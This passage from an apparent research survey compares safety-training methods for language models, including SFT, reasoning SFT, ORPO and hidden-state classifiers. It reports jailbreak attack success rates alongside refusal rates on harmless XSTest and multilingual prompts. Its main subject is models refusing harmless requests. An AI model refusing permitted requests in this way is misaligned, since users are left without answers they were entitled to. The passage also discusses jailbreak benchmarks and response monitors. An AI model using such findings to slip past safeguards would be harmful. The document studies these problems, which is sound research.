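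Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) report a real case of this kind in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained three base models with SFT, with SFT on answers that begin with reasoning about safety, and with ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT. Each cell gives, in percent, the ASR on 2,000 adversarial WildJailbreak prompts and then the share of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts that the model refused.

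| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.5 / 6.0 | 59.1 / 0.4 | 51.2 / 17.2 |
| SFT | 47.8 / 59.6 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 35.3 / 62.4 |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3 / 42.8 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 36.6 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 21.8 / 34.4 | 3.4 / 31.6 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

On Qwen, plain SFT and SFT with reasoning had nearly the same ASR, but plain SFT refused 62.4% of harmless prompts and SFT with reasoning refused 24.0%. On Llama, plain SFT refused the most harmless prompts of the three methods and also had the highest ASR, so its heavy over-refusal did not make the model safer. This fits the earlier results on naming the harm before refusing, where the content of the training answers mattered as much as the loss.

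ORPO's lower ASRs are harder to attribute to its loss because its training data also differed. Nguyen and colleagues trained both kinds of SFT on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, but trained ORPO on a separate set of 11,179 prompts with preferred and rejected answers. They also counted refusals by matching phrases, which would miss any nonsensical answers. Even so, text training clearly makes models refuse harmless requests, as OR-Bench showed for circuit breakers and DPO's results in the RepBend comparison had already suggested for text training.

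*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences for language models that write by filling in masked text. The defences refused under 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions on average, but they raised refusals on XSTest by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points. Tests of general ability alone would have missed this increase. The paper also found that a classifier reading hidden states from the prompt left XSTest refusals unchanged, while one reading hidden states from the response increased them. Monitoring the response catches more attacks, as Zou and colleagues argued, but here it also flagged more harmless answers.

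### Harmless prompts in other languages

Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen refused harmful and harmless Yoruba requests almost equally often. Their harmless prompts were everyday instructions, so the study doesn't show how the model responds to harmless but sensitive requests.

*TukaBench* (2026) gave models sensitive but harmless prompts in English and six African languages. The models often refused around half of them. The clearer difference between English and the African languages was in off-target or incoherent replies, which were more common in the African languages. Over-refusal should include these replies, since they also leave the user without an answer. Refusal rates alone therefore understate the problem for speakers of those languages. The incoherent replies probably have a different cause from the gibberish that circuit breakers produce, since *TukaBench* attributes them to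 poor comprehension of the language.

Refusal of harmless prompts doesn't always rise outside English. *PowerBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which one of two models refused some neutral prompts in English but none in Swahili. On the paper's own requests about shifts of power, 22 models refused about as often in Chinese as on average across eight languages. The paper also notes that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more safe ones, so comparisons between languages should use the same model.

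Safety training can spread across languages without a large rise in refusals, at least on the tests available. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) trained only the parts of a model used for safety in several languages, and reports that refusals on XSTest and on multilingual ability tests stayed close to the base model's. The ability tests consist of ordinary tasks, so low refusal on them is only weak evidence of how the model handles sensitive questions.

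A stricter test uses minimal pairs, which match each harmless prompt with a slightly different harmful one. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measures refusals of these harmless prompts separately in each language, including English and 16 languages held out of its safety training. Running the same test on SFT, DPO and circuit-breaker models that share a starting point would show whether over-refusal from either kind of loss spreads to languages not used in training.
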